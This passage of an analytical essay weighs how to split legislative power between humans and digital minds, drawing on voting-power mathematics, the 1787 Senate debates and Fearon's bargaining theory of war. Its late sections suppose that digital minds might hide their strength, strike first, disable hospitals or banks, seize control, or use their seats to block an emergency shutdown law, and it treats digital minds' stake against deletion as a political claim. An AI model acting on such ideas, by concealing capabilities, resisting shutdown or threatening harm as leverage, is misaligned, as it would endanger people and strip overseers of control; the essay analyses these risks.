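When there are only two units and each votes as a bloc, simple majority rule gives each side a veto if seats are split evenly, and gives one side complete control otherwise. A higher threshold lets a smaller bloc have a veto, but no threshold can give a bloc any power short of a veto. If laws needed two-thirds of the votes, any side with more than a third could block them, and with a threshold of 91 percent, humans could have a veto with only one-eleventh of the seats.

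An even split is also fragile. If one human legislator fell ill, the digital side could win by 50 votes to 49. The United States Senate lets the vice president break ties, but in an evenly split legislature of this kind, a tie-breaker would decide every question on which humans and digital minds disagreed. Drafters who wanted a mutual veto would do better to require a majority of each side, as parallel consent did in Northern Ireland.

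A chamber with a veto can demand an unrelated concession in return for passing a bill, whereas a chamber that only reviews bills may suggest changes and then give way. Wilson warned in 1787 that governments can fail through weakness as well as oppression, and that America was already suffering from weakness.

Deadlock might also be much worse for digital minds than for humans. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than we do. To a mind 1,000 times as fast as a human's, a one-year wait for a vote would feel like a thousand years. On the other hand, digital legislators might draft a 10,000-page bill in an hour, and humans would reasonably want time to read it.

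A power to delay would give them that time. Ellsworth defended the Senate by comparing it with the British House of Lords, a small group that could block laws to protect its rights. Madison replied that Ellsworth had earlier called the large states the aristocrats but now gave that role to the small ones. Parliament has since removed the Lords' veto over most bills, which they can now usually delay for only about a year. If humans could delay bills, even without equal seats, they could warn the public and propose amendments, and some digital legislators might change their minds.

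### Unequal stakes

The federal government owns about four-fifths of Nevada, so Nevadans have more at stake in federal land law than New Yorkers do. If a decision affects a small unit's members more deeply, it seems reasonable to give them more say than their numbers would justify. Some mathematics can make this reason more precise.

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, took the first step in 1946, when he sought a better measure of power than counting votes. *LS Penrose's limit theorem* explains that he defined a voter's power as the probability of being able to change a decision, assuming everyone else votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way.

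Suppose a town has 100 voters and a city has 10,000, and each votes by tossing a coin. The winning side will lead by about eight votes on average in the town and about 80 in the city, so the lead is ten times as large in a place with 100 times as many voters. A voter's chance of deciding the result is about 8 percent in the town and 0.8 percent in the city. To make up for this, the city's representative would need ten times as much power as the town's. In general, a unit's power should grow with the square root of its population.

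Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, reached a similar result from a different starting point. They looked for the weights that produce the greatest total benefit when each country sends one representative. The best weight for a country is the benefit its people can expect, on balance, when their representative gets her way. If 62 percent of them favour a proposal, 38 percent oppose it and everyone cares equally, the balance is 24 percent of the population.

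In one of their examples, two countries have one citizen each and another has three, and all five citizens make up their minds independently. Weights based on population would let the largest country decide everything. One vote per country gives a higher total expected benefit, 1.75 instead of 1.5. The largest country's citizens often disagree with each other, so its vote is weaker evidence of what they want than its population suggests.

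If everyone in a country agrees, however, the best weight is proportional to population. Most real countries are between independent voting and full agreement, because farmers or union members often agree with each other but not with everyone else. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* (Kirsch, 2006) also studies what happens when voters do not decide independently.

Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 80 billion digital minds, all with the same amount at stake. If voters were independent, the digital minds would together get about 3.2 times as much weight as the humans, since the square root of ten is about 3.2. If each side were unanimous, they would get ten times as much. An even split would be justified only if each human had about 3.2 times as much at stake as each digital mind in the first case, or ten times as much in the second.

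Those numbers are not absurd. By the same reasoning, equal Senate seats for Wyoming and California would be justified only if a Wyoming resident had about 8 or 67 times as much at stake as a Californian. That is hard to believe about most federal laws. It is easier to believe that humans would have ten times as much at stake as digital minds in a law that let factories make the air unbreathable.

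But the stakes would often be the other way round. If the legislature voted on whether owners could delete digital minds, digital minds would risk their lives and humans would risk some property. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest measuring extra life by how long it feels, not by the calendar. By that measure, a mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a human would have 1,000 times as much life to lose in each year. The best weights for two unanimous sides might be 1 to 10,000, so humans who want extra votes because they have more at stake could easily end up with fewer.

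Fixed seats are poorly suited to stakes that change from one bill to the next. Barberà and Jackson's model better supports a veto over particular subjects. If each side is unanimous, a human "no" should prevail over a digital "yes" whenever each human would lose more than ten times as much as each digital mind would gain. That might be true of a law that could kill most humans, but rarely of an ordinary budget.

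Weights also don't work as intended when there are only two blocs. If the human side had a weight of 1 and the digital side 3.2, the digital side would win every simple-majority vote on which they disagreed. The only way to give humans the intended share of influence would be to draw lots, with the human side deciding about 24 percent of the time. If legislators voted individually rather than as blocs, each side's influence would change more gradually with its weight.

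Copies make the results far more extreme. The table assumes that humans vote independently and that the 80 billion digital minds consist of 80 million copies of each of 1,000 designs. Copies of one design always vote the same way, while different designs vote independently.

| How the law counts copies | Best weights, humans to digital minds |
|---|---|
| Every copy counts | 1 to 28,000 |
| Each design counts once | 2,800 to 1 |

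Counting every copy gives digital minds an enormous weight because they agree with each other so much, while counting each design once gives humans an enormous weight because there are so few designs. The choice between counting copies and counting designs matters far more than the choice between square roots and simple proportions.

Counting every copy makes sense if votes represent welfare. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, so a law that hurt a million copies would be a million times as bad as one that hurt one copy. Counting each design once makes more sense if votes represent judgement, because asking a million identical minds about a tax bill tells us no more than asking one.

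Another problem with counting every copy is that a company could create copies to gain votes. Barberà and Jackson take the size of each country as given, which is reasonable because Germans do not have children to gain votes in the EU. Protecting the welfare of copies with rights would be safer, because rights do not let anyone outvote other people by making more minds.

The weights also depend on the assumption that opinions in one unit are independent of opinions in the other. If designers made digital minds want whatever humans wanted, a digital vote would partly repeat a human one. Barberà and Jackson show that fixed weights may not be best in such cases, because each unit's vote would also be evidence of what people in the other unit wanted.

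### Peace between groups that can harm each other

Some delegates in 1787 feared that the union would break up. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that the small states might find a foreign ally if the large ones abandoned them. Even someone who thought the small states were being unreasonable had good reason to accept equal seats if the alternative was war.

This reason fits humans and digital minds better than it fits the American states today, because the states are not going to attack each other. It requires only that each side can seriously harm the other and that both would prefer a deal. Humans might be able to cut the power to data centres, and digital minds might be able to disable hospitals or banks.

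James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows which deals could prevent war. Suppose humans and digital minds are dividing something worth 100. If they fought, each side would have an even chance of winning it all and would lose 10 from the fighting. Each side would therefore expect 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so both would prefer any deal that gave humans between 40 and 60, including an even split.

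If humans had only a 10 percent chance of winning, they would expect nothing from fighting, while digital minds would expect 90 − 10 = 80, which is more than they would get from an even split. In the early years, humans might be the stronger side and able to win easily, so they would have no need to give half the power to a few thousand digital minds. Strength therefore supports an even split only while the two sides are fairly well matched, and that period might be short if digital minds multiplied quickly.

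A bargain that rests on power lasts only while the balance of power holds. By Fearon's argument, an expected shift in power could also cause a war by itself. If humans knew that digital minds would break the deal in ten years, they would have a reason to attack now. Digital minds could foresee this and might attack first or hide how strong they were.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that "treaty bots" could help. These would be AI systems that both sides trusted to enforce an agreement, even after one side became much stronger. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the enforcer. The less capable side could therefore design it and the more capable side inspect it, since the less capable side would struggle to hide anything. But humans might not be able to design an enforcer strong enough to control minds far more capable than their own.

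A treaty that nobody could break would also be very hard to correct. If it gave half the seats to one million digital minds, or to the last million humans, it might keep doing so for centuries. Bostrom and Shulman themselves advise against making too many specific and permanent choices early.

Giving digital minds political power could make a conflict either more or less likely. If they had a legitimate way to pursue their goals, they would have less reason to deceive humans or seize control. But if they wanted to take over anyway, they would start from a stronger position, because half the seats would let them block an emergency law to shut down a dangerous system.

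Even if equal seats kept the peace, that would not make them fair. Shulman and Bostrom warn that basing each side's claims on its bargaining power comes "perilously close" to saying that might makes right. By the same reasoning, a group of digital minds that could not hurt anyone would get no votes, although it might need protection more than any other group. Humans would also get none once they became harmless. People who want humans to keep a share of power after that point need an argument that digital minds would accept even if they had nothing to fear from humans.

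| Reason for equal weight | What it assumes | Does it carry over to humans and digital minds? |
|---|---|---|
| **Founding bargain** | Both sides exist, can refuse and get something in return | Partly. Humans can bind themselves, but later minds have agreed to nothing, and engineered consent does not count for much |
| **Self-government** | Each unit can make laws that mostly affect its own members | Partly. Each kind could run some of its own affairs, but would not need equal votes on shared ones |
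| **Mixed interests** | Alliances regularly cross the lines between units | Partly. They might on ordinary questions, but less often on energy, copying and deletion |
| **Second look at legislation** | No single unit can block a law | Not at all if each side votes as a bloc, because equal weight becomes a mutual veto |
| **Unequal stakes** | Members of the smaller unit have much more at stake | Partly. It supports a veto on some subjects, but could give humans less weight on others |
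| **Peace** | Each side can seriously harm the other and prefers a deal | Fully while the two sides are well matched, and not at all once one of them is harmless |
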